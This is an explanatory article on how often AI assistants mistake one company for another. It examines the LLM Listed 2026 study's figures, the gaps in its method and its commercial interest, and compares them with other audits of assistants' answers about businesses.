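# How often AI assistants confuse one company with another: the LLM Listed study and the evidence around it

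## How an AI assistant answers a question about a company

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in prose, with or without searching the web. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity are among the best known. People now ask them questions they used to ask a search engine, such as what a firm does, where it works and what it charges. Sometimes the answer describes a different firm. LLM Listed, a London agency, reported in the press release *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) that the four assistants had confused 5% of 250 companies with another business.

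A customer might ask an AI assistant, "What does Northgate Plumbing in Leeds do?" (the firm is invented). The assistant can answer from stored knowledge, which is what its underlying model learned in training. It can also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or records after receiving the question and answering from those. Many answers mix the two, and the customer often cannot tell which parts came from which source.

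### Answering from stored knowledge

These assistants all run on large language models, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, gradually adjusting the parameters until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Facts end up in the parameters as a by-product. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this parametric memory and describes tests of whether a model can produce facts without an outside source. A model has no table of companies, so it cannot look up Northgate Plumbing and find an empty row.

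The model builds its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This works well for a famous manufacturer, because the training text repeated the same facts across thousands of pages. Northgate Plumbing may appear there only in a directory entry and two reviews, or not at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) states that most of the knowledge in training text appears only rarely, and that a model can lose or distort such knowledge both in training and when it answers.

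A model may fail to recall a fact even when its parameters store it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. The strongest had stored nearly all of them, and most of their errors came from failing to recall stored facts, especially rarer ones. Wikipedia facts are an easier test than facts about a local plumber, because a model may never have stored anything about a firm without a Wikipedia article.

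An AI assistant usually gives an answer even when it has no information about the company. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training rewards plausible text rather than true text, so the most likely answer is still fluent and confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student guessing in an exam. They argue that the usual ways of grading models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so developers end up with models that guess. According to earlier research reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026), the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. Developers can counter these tendencies by training a model to reply "I don't know", or to search when it lacks the information.

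A model that has never come across Northgate can still infer from its name that it repairs leaks, fits boilers and installs bathrooms in the Leeds area, and it will probably be right. Duane Forrester, who runs a company that measures AI answers, describes this pattern in *When AI Has Nothing On Your Company, It Describes Someone Else* (Search Engine Journal, 2026). He says the model answers a question about the industry and attaches the firm's name to the answer. Such an answer tends to pass a casual check because it is true of plumbers in general. A correct reply to "what does this company do?" is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has identified the company. Asking about its owner, its prices or the year it opened would be a harder test.

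### Answering with retrieval

With retrieval, the model's first output may be a search request instead of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, Claude searches for, among other things, facts about particular organisations that may have changed. Claude answers directly when a question draws on stable knowledge, such as mathematics or established facts. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also turn search on by hand. The question about Northgate Plumbing would therefore probably, but not certainly, trigger a search. Developers using Claude can also instruct it to search more or less readily, or leave the search tool out, so an audit of Claude's answers omits something important if it doesn't report whether Claude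 could search.

The assistant then writes a search query. ChatGPT typically turns the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send narrower ones after reading the first results. Google's version, which it calls query fan-out, generates several related queries at once. For Northgate these might be "Northgate Plumbing Leeds services" and "Northgate Plumbing Leeds reviews". ChatGPT can also add a location that it estimates from the user's internet address. In OpenAI's example, a request for good restaurants nearby becomes a search for the top restaurants in San Francisco. The added location helps there, but a customer in York who asks about "Northgate Plumbing" without mentioning Leeds could end up with a search for a plumber in York.

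The search returns a short list of pages, which are the assistant's only source of information about the firm at this stage. Google's AI features use the same ranking systems as its ordinary search and can also draw on Google Business Profiles, where firms list details such as their address and opening hours. Claude receives each result with its web address, its title and the date the site last changed. Newer versions of the tool let Claude write a small program to discard irrelevant material before it reads the rest. A page can rank highly for the words in a query even if it is about the wrong firm. For Northgate, the list might include the firm's own website, its Business Profile, a trade directory, an entry in the company register, and the home page of a plumbing merchant in Darlington that is also called Northgate.

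Finally, the model writes a summary using the text of those pages. In Anthropic's worked example, the question is when Claude Shannon, the mathematician, was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", finds the Wikipedia article, and gives the date with a citation to a short passage from it. This is easy because there is one famous person and one obvious page. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives a harder example. A search for "When is ACL 2024?" brings up both the Austin City Limits music festival and the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the model has to keep the two sets of dates apart. The Northgate results pose the same problem, and they are harder to tell apart because both businesses deal in plumbing.

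Citations help readers trace a sentence to its source, but readers still have to check that the page is about the right Northgate. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source.

### Why a name does not pick out a company

An *entity* is a particular thing in the world, such as a company, as distinct from its name. Several entities can share a name, and an entity can have more than one name.

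Company registers prevent this only within limits. In the UK, Companies House's *Incorporation and names* sets out the rule that nobody may register a company under a name that is the "same as" one already on the index. When comparing two names, the registrar ignores a fixed list of elements, including "Limited", "UK", "& company", a leading "the", most punctuation and the spaces between words. Under this test, Plum Technology Ltd is the same as Plum Technology & Company Ltd, and Northgate Plumbing Ltd would block Northgate Plumbing UK Ltd.

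But "Leeds" and "Heating" are not on the list, so Northgate Plumbing Leeds Ltd and Northgate Plumbing & Heating Ltd would both pass the "same as" test, and a customer could easily take either for the original. Companies in the same group are also exempt if the existing company consents, so a parent and its subsidiary can have names that count as the same even if they do different work.

Another rule covers names that are "too like" an earlier one, meaning they differ by only a few characters or look and sound the same. The GOV.UK page *Choose company name* gives the example of Easy Electrics For You Ltd and EZ Electrix 4U Ltd. The rule applies only if somebody complains, and any order to change the name must come within 12 months of its registration. Companies House cannot consider where the two companies are or whether they do similar work, although a person would use those facts to tell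 two companies called Northgate apart.

All of this concerns registered names, which are often not the names customers use. A business may trade under another name, and the Companies Act does not provide for registering trading names. A sole trader in Leeds can trade as "Northgate Plumbing" while an unrelated Northgate Plumbing Ltd operates in Exeter. A limited company must show its registered name on its website, but the link between that name and its trading name may appear only in a line at the foot of a page. The Intellectual Property Office, not Companies House, registers trade marks, and registering a company name does not by itself give trade mark protection, according to Companies House's *Choosing a company name trading name or trade mark* (2019).

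Company name rules outside the UK are separate. The Hong Kong Companies Registry, for instance, applies restrictions under its own ordinance, and a company there can share its name with one in Britain. Distinctive names may also be getting scarcer. World IP Review's *‘Intakegate’*, an October 2026 article about legal technology firms with near-identical products, refers to a dwindling pool of trade marks.

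Firms also rename themselves, merge, sell their trading names and close, while old directory entries and news stories stay online. A UK company can be uniquely identified by its registered number, which appears with its name on the certificate of incorporation. But few customers know this number, and they don't usually include it when they ask ChatGPT about a business such as a plumber.

### The kinds of error

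To decide whether an answer is wrong, an auditor compares it with a reference record, the source that the audit treats as true. This is often the company's website or its Google Business Profile. Suppose the record shows that Northgate Plumbing mainly fits boilers in Leeds, that it also installs bathrooms, and that Anna Cole bought it from Tom Reed in 2024. The other Northgate, in Darlington, sells pipes to the trade. An assistant could then make these errors.

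| Kind of error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confusion | An answer about one company describes a different company | "Northgate Plumbing is a Darlington merchant that sells pipes to the trade." |
| Merged answer | An answer combines facts about two or more entities as if they were one | "Northgate Plumbing fits boilers in Leeds and sells pipes from its Darlington warehouse." |
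| Omission | An answer leaves out something important | "Northgate Plumbing installs bathrooms in Leeds." |
| Outdated fact | A statement was once true and no longer is | "Tom Reed owns Northgate Plumbing." |
| Invented fact | No source supports a statement | "Northgate Plumbing won a regional trade award in 2021." |
| Non-answer | The assistant declines or replies that it does not know | "I could not find reliable information about this firm." |

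Merged answers are probably the hardest for a customer to spot. A plain identity confusion may at least look odd to someone who wanted a boiler repaired, but every fact in the merged example is true of some Northgate, even though the answer as a whole is false. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) makes this point. Lee and colleagues, from whom the term comes, consider merged answers the most problematic of the incomplete answers they classify.

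The other categories involve more judgement than the table suggests. No short answer lists everything a firm does, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. Judging whether a fact is outdated depends on a reference record that may itself be outdated. If Northgate never updated its website after the sale, an assistant that correctly names Anna Cole will be marked down. A non-answer contains nothing false and may be the best reply available for a firm with almost no public information, though an auditor could reasonably count it as a failure to inform.

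One answer can contain several errors. "Northgate Plumbing, owned by Tom Reed, installs bathrooms in Leeds, sells pipes from a Darlington warehouse and won a regional trade award in 2021" names a former owner, another firm's warehouse and an invented award, and it leaves out the boilers. Auditors might count this as one wrong answer or as four errors. They also can't tell the cause from the wording, since Tom Reed's name could have come from training or from an old page the assistant had just fetched.

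### The AI visibility industry

Most of the people who count such errors also sell help with them. They work in the AI visibility industry, made up of agencies and software firms that measure how AI assistants present businesses and offer to improve it. The industry is often called answer engine optimisation (AEO) or generative engine optimisation (GEO), and much of it grew out of search engine optimisation, the work of getting websites to rank well in search results.

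LLM Listed says in its entry in Clutch's directory of agencies, *Contact LLM Listed*, that its work includes tracking assistants' answers to set prompts, writing question-and-answer pages, and "schema optimization", which means adding machine-readable labels to a website. Profound, a software firm, does more to correct errors. AdExchanger's *AI Is Spreading Inaccurate Information About Brands* describes its FactCheck tool, which compares assistants' answers with documents the client supplied and flags the differences. Profound's software can rewrite the page if the error comes from the client's own site, produce new pages to counteract the error if it comes from a competitor's site, or draft an email asking for a correction if it comes from an independent writer.

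Google tells website owners that many suggested AEO and GEO "hacks" do not work, and that its AI features require no special labels or files. This advice covers only Google Search, so it may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

These firms find customers partly through studies. Trust Signals' *LLM Visibility Services* offers clients "original research packaged as data-driven stories that earn coverage and backlinks". A backlink is a link from another website, which can help a site rank in search. A firm that publishes its own study gets the same coverage, and an alarming result also helps sell its service for fixing the problem. A company that sells corrections has little reason to publicise a study that found few errors, though this does not make the figures false. LLM Listed had earlier issued a press release on whether UK businesses appear in AI answers at all. Its August 2026 release announced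 the 5% figure together with the launch of LLM Listed Brand Protection, a service for finding and addressing false AI answers about companies.

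## The LLM Listed study: what it tested and what its figures mean

LLM Listed announced its results on 13 August 2026 and attributed them to its *State of AI Business Accuracy Report 2026*. The 250 companies came from 20 industries. The agency looked at how the four assistants recommended companies and how they described each company's identity, leadership, location, products, services, pricing and reputation. It presented its new Brand Protection service as a response to the findings.

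The release gives some figures as shares of "responses", meaning individual answers, and others as shares of companies.

| What the assistants did | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the company's core purpose correctly | 92% | Responses |
| Left out important products, services or specialist capabilities | 28% | Responses |
| Confused the company with a different business | 5% | Companies, in the headline and opening sentence; unstated in the list of findings |
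| Identified the founders correctly | 70% | Responses |
| Identified the headquarters correctly | 85% | Responses |
| Gave a specific price | 23% | Pricing answers |
| Gave broadly consistent recommendations, across all four assistants | 46% | Companies |
| Differed materially, in at least one assistant's case, in describing or recommending the company | 54% | Companies |
| Materially misunderstood local businesses more often than national brands | Four times as likely | Unstated |
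| Used companies' own websites as sources | 40% | Recommendation responses |
| Used Reddit as a source | 35% | Recommendation responses |

The 46% and 54% figures add up to 100%, so they are almost certainly one result stated twice. The four assistants broadly agreed about 115 companies, and at least one differed on the other 135.

### What LLM Listed did not disclose

LLM Listed presents these findings without explaining how it chose the companies, what it asked, which versions of the assistants it used, whether they could search the web, how many times it asked each question, who graded the answers, or what reference record the graders used. It also doesn't name any company that the assistants confused with another or quote a wrong answer. The full report may include some of these details. Nobody can repeat the study without them, and several could change the 5% figure substantially.

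The choice of companies matters most, because a sample full of firms with names like Northgate Plumbing will produce more confusion than one of firms with invented, distinctive names. The study covered 250 companies in 20 industries, an average of 12.5 per industry. The release doesn't give the split between local businesses and national brands, or the country the companies come from.

The wording of the questions could matter nearly as much. An assistant asked "What does Northgate Plumbing do?" could confuse the firm with the merchant in Darlington. Adding "in Leeds" to the question gives the assistant a way to tell the two apart, and adding the firm's web address would make the question easier still. Customers probably ask all three kinds of question, so a fair test could use any of them, but their error rates would differ.

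At least some assistants were probably searching the web when they answered the recommendation questions, since 40% of those responses used companies' own websites and 35% used Reddit. These figures don't show whether the assistants also searched when LLM Listed asked about founders or headquarters. They also don't show which model produced each answer, and a company such as OpenAI or Google may offer several at once.

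Assistants can give different answers to the same question, so the number of runs matters too. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which examines how often assistants mention brands and cite websites, recommends at least seven runs per prompt per day. Ben Harper, LLM Listed's founder, similarly says in the release that "checking one platform once is not enough". If the agency followed this advice, it would have needed a rule for classifying a company that an assistant confused in one run and described correctly in six. Counting every such company as confused would produce a higher rate than counting only those with repeated errors.

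One question on each of the seven topics, put once to four assistants about 250 companies, would produce 7,000 answers. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 230 hours. Clutch lists LLM Listed as having two to nine employees, so the agency may have used a language model for some of the grading. This is common practice, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. A model that mistakes Northgate for the Darlington merchant, and has no reference record to check against, would mark the confused answer as accurate, and the 5% figure would then be too low.

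### Twelve or thirteen companies

Five per cent of 250 is 12.5, which can't be a number of companies. If the agency rounded a share of companies to the nearest whole per cent, it counted either 12 companies (4.8%) or 13 (5.2%). Otherwise the 5% is a share of something else, such as answers.

Even if every answer was graded perfectly, a count of 12 or 13 leaves much uncertainty. If LLM Listed had drawn its companies at random from all the companies in those 20 industries, a second draw would probably have contained a few more or a few fewer confused companies. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson method, which works well for small percentages, gives an interval of 2.8% to 8.2% for 12 companies out of 250, and 3.1% to 8.7% for 13. So "one in 20" is compatible with a true rate between about one company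 in 35 and one in 12.

This range accounts only for random variation in which companies were sampled. If LLM Listed picked the companies by hand or took them from a list of prospective clients, the true rate among businesses in general could lie outside the range. The range doesn't account for grading mistakes either.

The count is also too small to divide much further. Thirteen confused companies across 20 industries average fewer than one per industry, so a ranking of industries by confusion would be mostly noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) shows the same problem in a larger set of figures. In a sample of 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%. The intervals overlapped, running from 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4% to 8% for Runner's World, so the sample could not establish which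 site the assistant cited more often in general.

### Rate per company and rate per answer

The rate per company is the share of companies with at least one error. The rate per answer is the share of all answers that contain an error. If four assistants each give one answer about each of 100 companies, and eight of the 400 answers are confused, the rate per answer is 2%. The rate per company is 8% if those eight answers concern eight different companies, but 2% if all four assistants confused the same two.

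The share of businesses affected by errors can be much larger than the share of claims or answers that contain them. Relevant Audience, a marketing agency, describes an audit in which 20 of 182 businesses (11.0%) had at least one incorrect claim made about them, although only 24 of 1,257 claims (1.9%) were incorrect. IT Brief UK reported another audit in which half of the small and medium-sized firms had at least one false fact stated about them, while 11 in 100 questions about them produced false or missing information.

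LLM Listed doesn't make clear whether its 5% figure is a share of companies or of responses. The headline refers to "one in 20 companies" and the opening sentence to "5% of companies". But the list of findings begins with "28% of responses omitted important products" and continues, "5% confused the company with a different business", which seems to mean 5% of responses. The headline is more explicit and perhaps more likely to be right, though headline writers sometimes describe a share of responses as a share of companies.

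The two readings have quite different consequences. Suppose that 5% is a rate per company, that each assistant gave one answer in which it could have confused the company, and that one assistant's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. If each assistant has a probability *p* of confusing a company, the probability that all four avoid confusion is (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a *p* of about 1.3%, which means each assistant would have confused about three of the 250 companies.

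If 5% is the rate per answer, the probability that all four assistants avoid confusing a company is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. About 18.5% of companies, or 46 of the 250, would then have at least one confused answer. "One in 20 companies" would badly understate how many companies are affected, which would be surprising from an agency that sells corrections.

A customer who asks only one assistant cares about the rate per answer, which is 1.3% on one reading and 5% on the other. A business owner wants all four assistants to identify the business correctly, so the rate per company matters more.

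Both calculations assume one relevant answer from each assistant. With one answer on each of seven topics, there would be 28 answers per company, and a 5% rate per answer would imply that assistants confused about 76% of companies with another company at least once. That is hard to believe, because it assumes the answers are independent, and an assistant's answers about one company are far from independent. An assistant that has found the right website for a question about products will probably use it for a question about headquarters too.

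### Why the assistants probably share their errors

The four assistants' results are probably not independent, for a similar reason. If the merchant in Darlington is much more prominent on the web than the plumber in Leeds, all four models have probably seen more about the merchant in training, and all four may find the merchant's home page when they search. Every assistant is less likely to confuse a company that has a unique name and a detailed website with another. The four should therefore often confuse the same companies.

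Experiments on other tasks support this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, using examples for which the preferred response was already known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

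Models also tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

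None of these tests used open questions about companies, which allow many more possible wrong answers. But a well-known namesake may mislead assistants in much the same way as an attractive wrong option. Assistants clearly don't share all their errors, since LLM Listed found that at least one assistant differed materially from the rest on 54% of companies.

The table below shows how much the overlap matters, again assuming one relevant answer from each assistant. The correlation of 0.56 comes from the judging experiment, and the column for it uses the beta-binomial model, a standard model for errors that cluster. That column is an illustration, because nobody has published the correlation for LLM Listed's companies.

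| If 5% is the share of | Then the share of | No two assistants confuse the same company | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | All four confuse the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Answers is | 1.25% | 1.3% | About 2.6% | 5% |
| Answers | Companies is | 20% | 18.5% | About 9% | 5% |

If the assistants share errors nearly this often, the choice between the two readings matters less than it does in the calculation that assumes independent errors, and the 18.5% is probably too high. But shared errors also make it less reliable for a customer to check one assistant's answer by asking another, since the second may repeat the mistake.

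### The other figures

The 92% for core purpose is the most reassuring result, but the test was easy. Forrester's account of industry-level answers suggests that an assistant can often work out what a firm does from its name. An answer about the wrong business will usually get the core purpose wrong too, unless both businesses are in the same trade. If 5% of answers were about the wrong business, that confusion could account for more than half of the 8% that missed the core purpose. If only 1.3% were, it would account for about a sixth, and other causes such as non-answers and bad guesses would explain most of the failures.

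The assistants did worse on questions that are harder to answer from a company's name alone, scoring 70% on founders and 85% on headquarters. LLM Listed doesn't separate wrong names from non-answers or incomplete lists of co-founders in the other 30% of founder responses, so the rate of false founders could be close to 30% or quite small.

The 28% figure for omissions depends on the question asked and on what counts as "important". A short answer about where a company has its headquarters will naturally leave out its products, and it would be strange to count that as an omission. LLM Listed presumably counted only answers that should have described products or services, although it gives the base simply as "responses". A company's own staff would probably consider more services important than a customer would.

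The assistants gave specific figures in 23% of pricing answers. This is not an error rate, because some of the prices may have been correct, especially if they came from a page the graders didn't find. LLM Listed reports that "many" of the figures seemed speculative or could not be confidently linked to authoritative public sources, but it doesn't give a number. The other 77% of pricing answers contained no specific figure, which is reasonable for firms that quote for each job.

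Assistants plausibly misunderstand local businesses more often because they have so little text about them to learn from. The audit that IT Brief UK reported found name confusion rates of 4% for smaller firms and 0.7% for large ones. But LLM Listed's "four times" could mean 40% against 10%, or 2% against 0.5%, which would call for very different levels of concern. LLM Listed doesn't define "materially misunderstood" or give the counts. If the sample had contained 125 companies of each kind, with 12 local businesses and three national brands misunderstood, the ratio would be four, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 14. Larger counts would narrow that interval.

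The 46% figure for consistent recommendations is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some disagreement between assistants is ordinary variation from one run to the next. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) found that repeating a question to the same assistant changed the first item in its list 32% of the time. A comparison based on one run per assistant would count this variation as a difference between assistants. Second, four assistants might agree by never recommending a company, and LLM Listed doesn't explain whether it counted that as consistent.

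Sielinski distinguishes *citation prevalence*, the share of responses that cite a website at least once, from *citation share*, the website's share of all citations. If an answer cites ten pages and one is the company's own, the answer counts fully towards the prevalence of company websites, but that page makes up only a tenth of its citations. LLM Listed's 40% and 35% appear to be prevalence figures, which would make them compatible with the finding in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), a paper describing the visibility platform Ranqo, that a brand's own site supplies only a small share of citations. It is unclear whether "companies' own websites" means the website of the company under test or that of any company in the answer. In a list of recommended plumbers, for example, most of the websites may belong to competitors.

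### The June 2026 study

LLM Listed had issued a similar release two months earlier, on 9 June. *87% Of UK Businesses Are Invisible In AI Search, New Study Finds* covers 500 UK business websites in sectors such as law, finance, software and healthcare. The agency asked the same four assistants commercially relevant questions and looked for each company in the answers. It reported that 87% did not appear for their primary commercial search terms, 8% appeared consistently on all the major platforms, and 76% were outranked by competitors. It also found that 91% showed no evidence of an "AI visibility strategy" and that fewer than 15% had content specifically designed to help AI systems find and cite them.

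"Invisible" is a strong word for this result. An assistant asked to recommend employment lawyers in Manchester will name a handful of firms, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a median of six items in the lists they collected. If there are 100 firms to choose from, a list of six will leave out 94, however good the assistant is. A customer who asks about one of the missing firms by name may still get an accurate answer. The 87% therefore depends heavily on how many competitors each company has and how broad the questions were. The release gives neither the questions nor a method for choosing the 500 companies, so the headline's generalisation from those companies to "UK businesses" has no visible support.

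The June figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 87% of companies didn't appear, we would expect competitors to have outranked at least 87%, but the reported figure is 76%. Perhaps some answers named no companies, or "outranked" had a narrower meaning. The change from June to August is odder. If 87% of companies appeared on none of the four assistants in June and 8% appeared on all of them, the assistants agreed about whether to include 95% of companies. In August, they gave consistent recommendations for only 46%. LLM Listed may have asked different questions or counted consistency differently, but neither release includes definitions that would explain the change.

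The 91% figure, for those without a strategy, is more a measure of the market for the agency's services than of how AI assistants behave. It could be accurate, since few plumbers or solicitors have hired anyone to improve their standing in ChatGPT. But a company without such a strategy could still appear in answers because it is well known.

In *87% of UK Businesses ‘Invisible’ in AI Search Results*, written for the technology news site DIGIT, Turner repeated nearly all of the release, including the figures and Harper's quotations, without asking how the agency had chosen the companies. An article like this adds another source for the study to search results without any further check of the figures.

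### How a seller's interest can shape a study

LLM Listed has a commercial interest in these results. On Product Hunt, it advertises a free scan that shows a business whether AI models recommend it, who appears instead, and what it could do about it. On its Clutch profile, the agency says it sends "hundreds of thousands of prompt chains" to language models to feature its clients' brands, and that projects start at $1,000.

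This kind of interest can influence a study without anyone lying. An agency naturally tests the kinds of businesses it hopes to sell to, and if those are small firms with little written about them, the error rate will be higher than for businesses in general. Definitions leave more room for influence, because someone who spends the day looking for problems may count an omission as "important" or a misunderstanding as "material" when a customer would not, and that produces a larger figure.

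A seller can also choose which figures to emphasize. If 28% of responses have omissions and four independent assistants each give one relevant answer per company, about 73% of companies would have at least one response with an omission. Both figures would describe the same data, and a seller can report the more striking one. It can also lead with a ratio such as "four times more likely" and leave out the underlying rates, or run several analyses and put the worst result in the headline. LLM Listed could have led its August release with the assistants' 92% success on core purpose, but it included that figure further down.

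A seller's interest doesn't always favour the biggest number, either. Harper's warning against checking once is sound advice, but also an argument for buying continuous monitoring. Sellers also have the means and some reason to be accurate. They work with these assistants every day and can afford to collect thousands of answers, and a prospective client can test a claim by asking ChatGPT about its own business. For many questions about live assistants, a seller's audit is the only measurement available. Discarding it because the seller paid for it would leave less evidence, so it makes more sense to look at how much of the work the seller has opened to inspection.

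One example is *Report 05* (2026), a small study by AIBuilder Marketplace, another business with something to sell. It checks ChatGPT's answers about the prices of the same 20 business software tools every month. The report gives the question, the date and the US setting, and explains that an answer counts only if the researchers captured the vendor's pricing page on the same day. Seventeen answers met that condition, and eight of them contained at least one price that was not on the page. The marketplace warns that such a price is not necessarily wrong, because it might come from another page or region, or from a currency conversion. It has published the checked answers as a data file, so readers who disagree with the scoring can redo it.

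## Other audits of whether assistants describe the right business

Several other audits have checked whether assistants describe the right business, and most give more detail about their methods than LLM Listed did. None was designed to measure identity confusion alone, so finding the closest figure in each takes some interpretation.

### Comparing an answer with a Google profile

The largest audit comes from Insites, a British firm whose software helps marketing agencies sell AI visibility services to local businesses. As Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* describes, the firm took 10,000 US local businesses from its own auditing platform and asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about each one. It first published the results in May 2026. ChatGPT identified 93.59% of the businesses and Perplexity 93.15%. Insites then compared the details in the answers with each business's Google Business Profile.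 Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* gives these results for the businesses that each assistant found:

| Result | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All details matched | 55.58% | 48.05% |
| Wrong phone number | 30.09% | 38.81% |
| Wrong website | 15.59% | 16.9% |
| Wrong business name | 6.38% | 5.18% |
| No details matched | 1.68% | 1.04% |

Both columns add up to nearly 110% because one answer can contain several errors. Perplexity gave more wrong phone numbers than ChatGPT but slightly fewer wrong names, so an assistant that is worse on details isn't necessarily worse at finding the right firm.

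Insites interprets the last row as cases in which the assistant described a rival or an unrelated company, which would be about 157 businesses for ChatGPT and 97 for Perplexity. This row is the closest the audit comes to a count of identity confusion, but it could be too high or too low. In some of those cases, the assistant may have invented a business rather than confused two real ones. The row would also miss many mix-ups between firms that share a name. If ChatGPT answered a question about Northgate Plumbing in Leeds by describing a Northgate Plumbing in Exeter, the name would match, so Insites would record a wrong phone number and website but wouldn't count the answer in the last row.

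Such answers would be among the 15.59% with the wrong website, along with answers that gave an old web address or a directory page. Adding the two rows gives a rough upper limit of 17% for ChatGPT's rate of identity confusion. The true rate is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since there are many ordinary ways to get a website wrong.

The phone figures are the least useful for judging whether an assistant has identified the right business. Many businesses use call-tracking numbers, which forward to the main line, to count the calls from each advert or listing. Suppose Northgate has one number on its Google profile and another on its website. Both reach the plumber, but if ChatGPT gives the website number, the audit records an error. This probably happened often, because the assistants cited a business's own website in 72% of the queries that tested whether they knew the business,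 according to Insites' *New Study of 10,000 Local Businesses Reveals What AI Actually Uses* (2026).

Out-of-date profiles have a similar effect, since an assistant that gives a firm's new number will be marked wrong. They can also hide errors, because an assistant that repeats the old number will be marked right. Insites acknowledges both problems but argues that measurement noise alone can't explain a gap this large. That seems right for the overall result, although Insites doesn't estimate how many mismatches were false alarms.

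An audit's results can depend heavily on which record the answers are checked against. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* reports an index by SOCi, a marketing software firm, that covers nearly 350,000 locations of 2,751 brands. Business profile information was about 68% accurate on ChatGPT and Perplexity but 100% accurate on Gemini, which draws on Google Maps. Gemini's perfect score is much less remarkable if the graders checked its answers against the same Google data it had read.

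The wrong-name rates of 6.38% and 5.18% depend on how strictly Insites compared names, which its articles don't explain. If "Northgate Plumbing & Heating" counts as a mismatch for "Northgate Plumbing", many of these errors are harmless. Software that compares names can also make mistakes. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of which brands assistants recommend, first counted the accountancy firm EY in 2,912 answers because its program matched the letters "ey" inside words such as "they" and "journey". A stricter version found EY in 437 answers.

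### Judging the identity directly

WebMax Canada (2026), a web design firm that also sells an AI visibility service, tested more directly whether assistants found the right business. Its results, announced on 13 August, the same day as LLM Listed's, were far more reassuring. Its researchers prepared an answer key for 16 Canadian businesses, then gave the same research instructions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Augure, a Canadian assistant. They scored 11 fields per answer, including identity, website, location and phone number.

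ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each identified the intended business in all 16 cases and were accurate on 96.9% to 100% of the scorable fields they answered. Augure often failed to return results and covered only 17.8% of the fields, so it adds little evidence either way. Across all four assistants, the researchers classified two of 704 fields as outright incorrect.

Sixteen businesses are too few to show that confusion is rare. If an assistant confuses a share *p* of all businesses, the probability that it confuses none of 16 chosen at random is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That probability is 44% when *p* is 5%, and it falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. Finding no confusions among 16 businesses is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 17%.

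The three assistants' 48 answers aren't independent, because they all concern the same 16 businesses and assistants tend to find the same businesses difficult. The upper limit is therefore higher than the 6% or so that 48 independent answers would give. A clean result would have to cover 59 businesses to rule out a rate of 5%. The release doesn't name the 16 businesses or explain how WebMax Canada chose them, so a reader can't tell whether any had a namesake.

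The study suggests that confusion might begin with conflicting public information. Seven of the businesses had conflicts of this kind, such as two different addresses. Two addresses under one name can mean that a firm has moved or that there are two firms, and an assistant that doesn't notice the conflict can't ask which is true. ChatGPT noticed or preserved 92.9% of the conflicts (a score of 6.5 out of 7), Claude 64.3% (4.5) and Gemini 28.6% (2). With only seven cases, the differences between assistants are uncertain.

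*AI Recognizes 96% Of Brands But Mentions Almost None, New Study Finds* is a sponsored article by Victorious, a search marketing agency, about its own report for the second quarter of 2026. Victorious asked eight AI products to describe 175 brands in law, healthcare, software, finance and retail, and could grade the answers about 140 of them. The graders compared each answer with the brand's own website and labelled it correct, vague, outdated, wrong or not recognised. The headline result is that the products described 96% of brands accurately.

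However, the 96% can't be a simple average of the eight products. Michael Transon, the agency's founder, says in Victorious' *Why Does AI Mention Some Brands and Not Others?* (2026) that Perplexity was right only about two-thirds of the time. Even if the six products other than Perplexity and Meta AI had been perfect, Meta AI would have needed to score about 97% for the average to round to 96%, but it recognised 46% of the software brands. The 96% is more likely the share of brands that at least one product, or most products, described correctly. A brand that Perplexity mistook for another company could then still count as accurately described.

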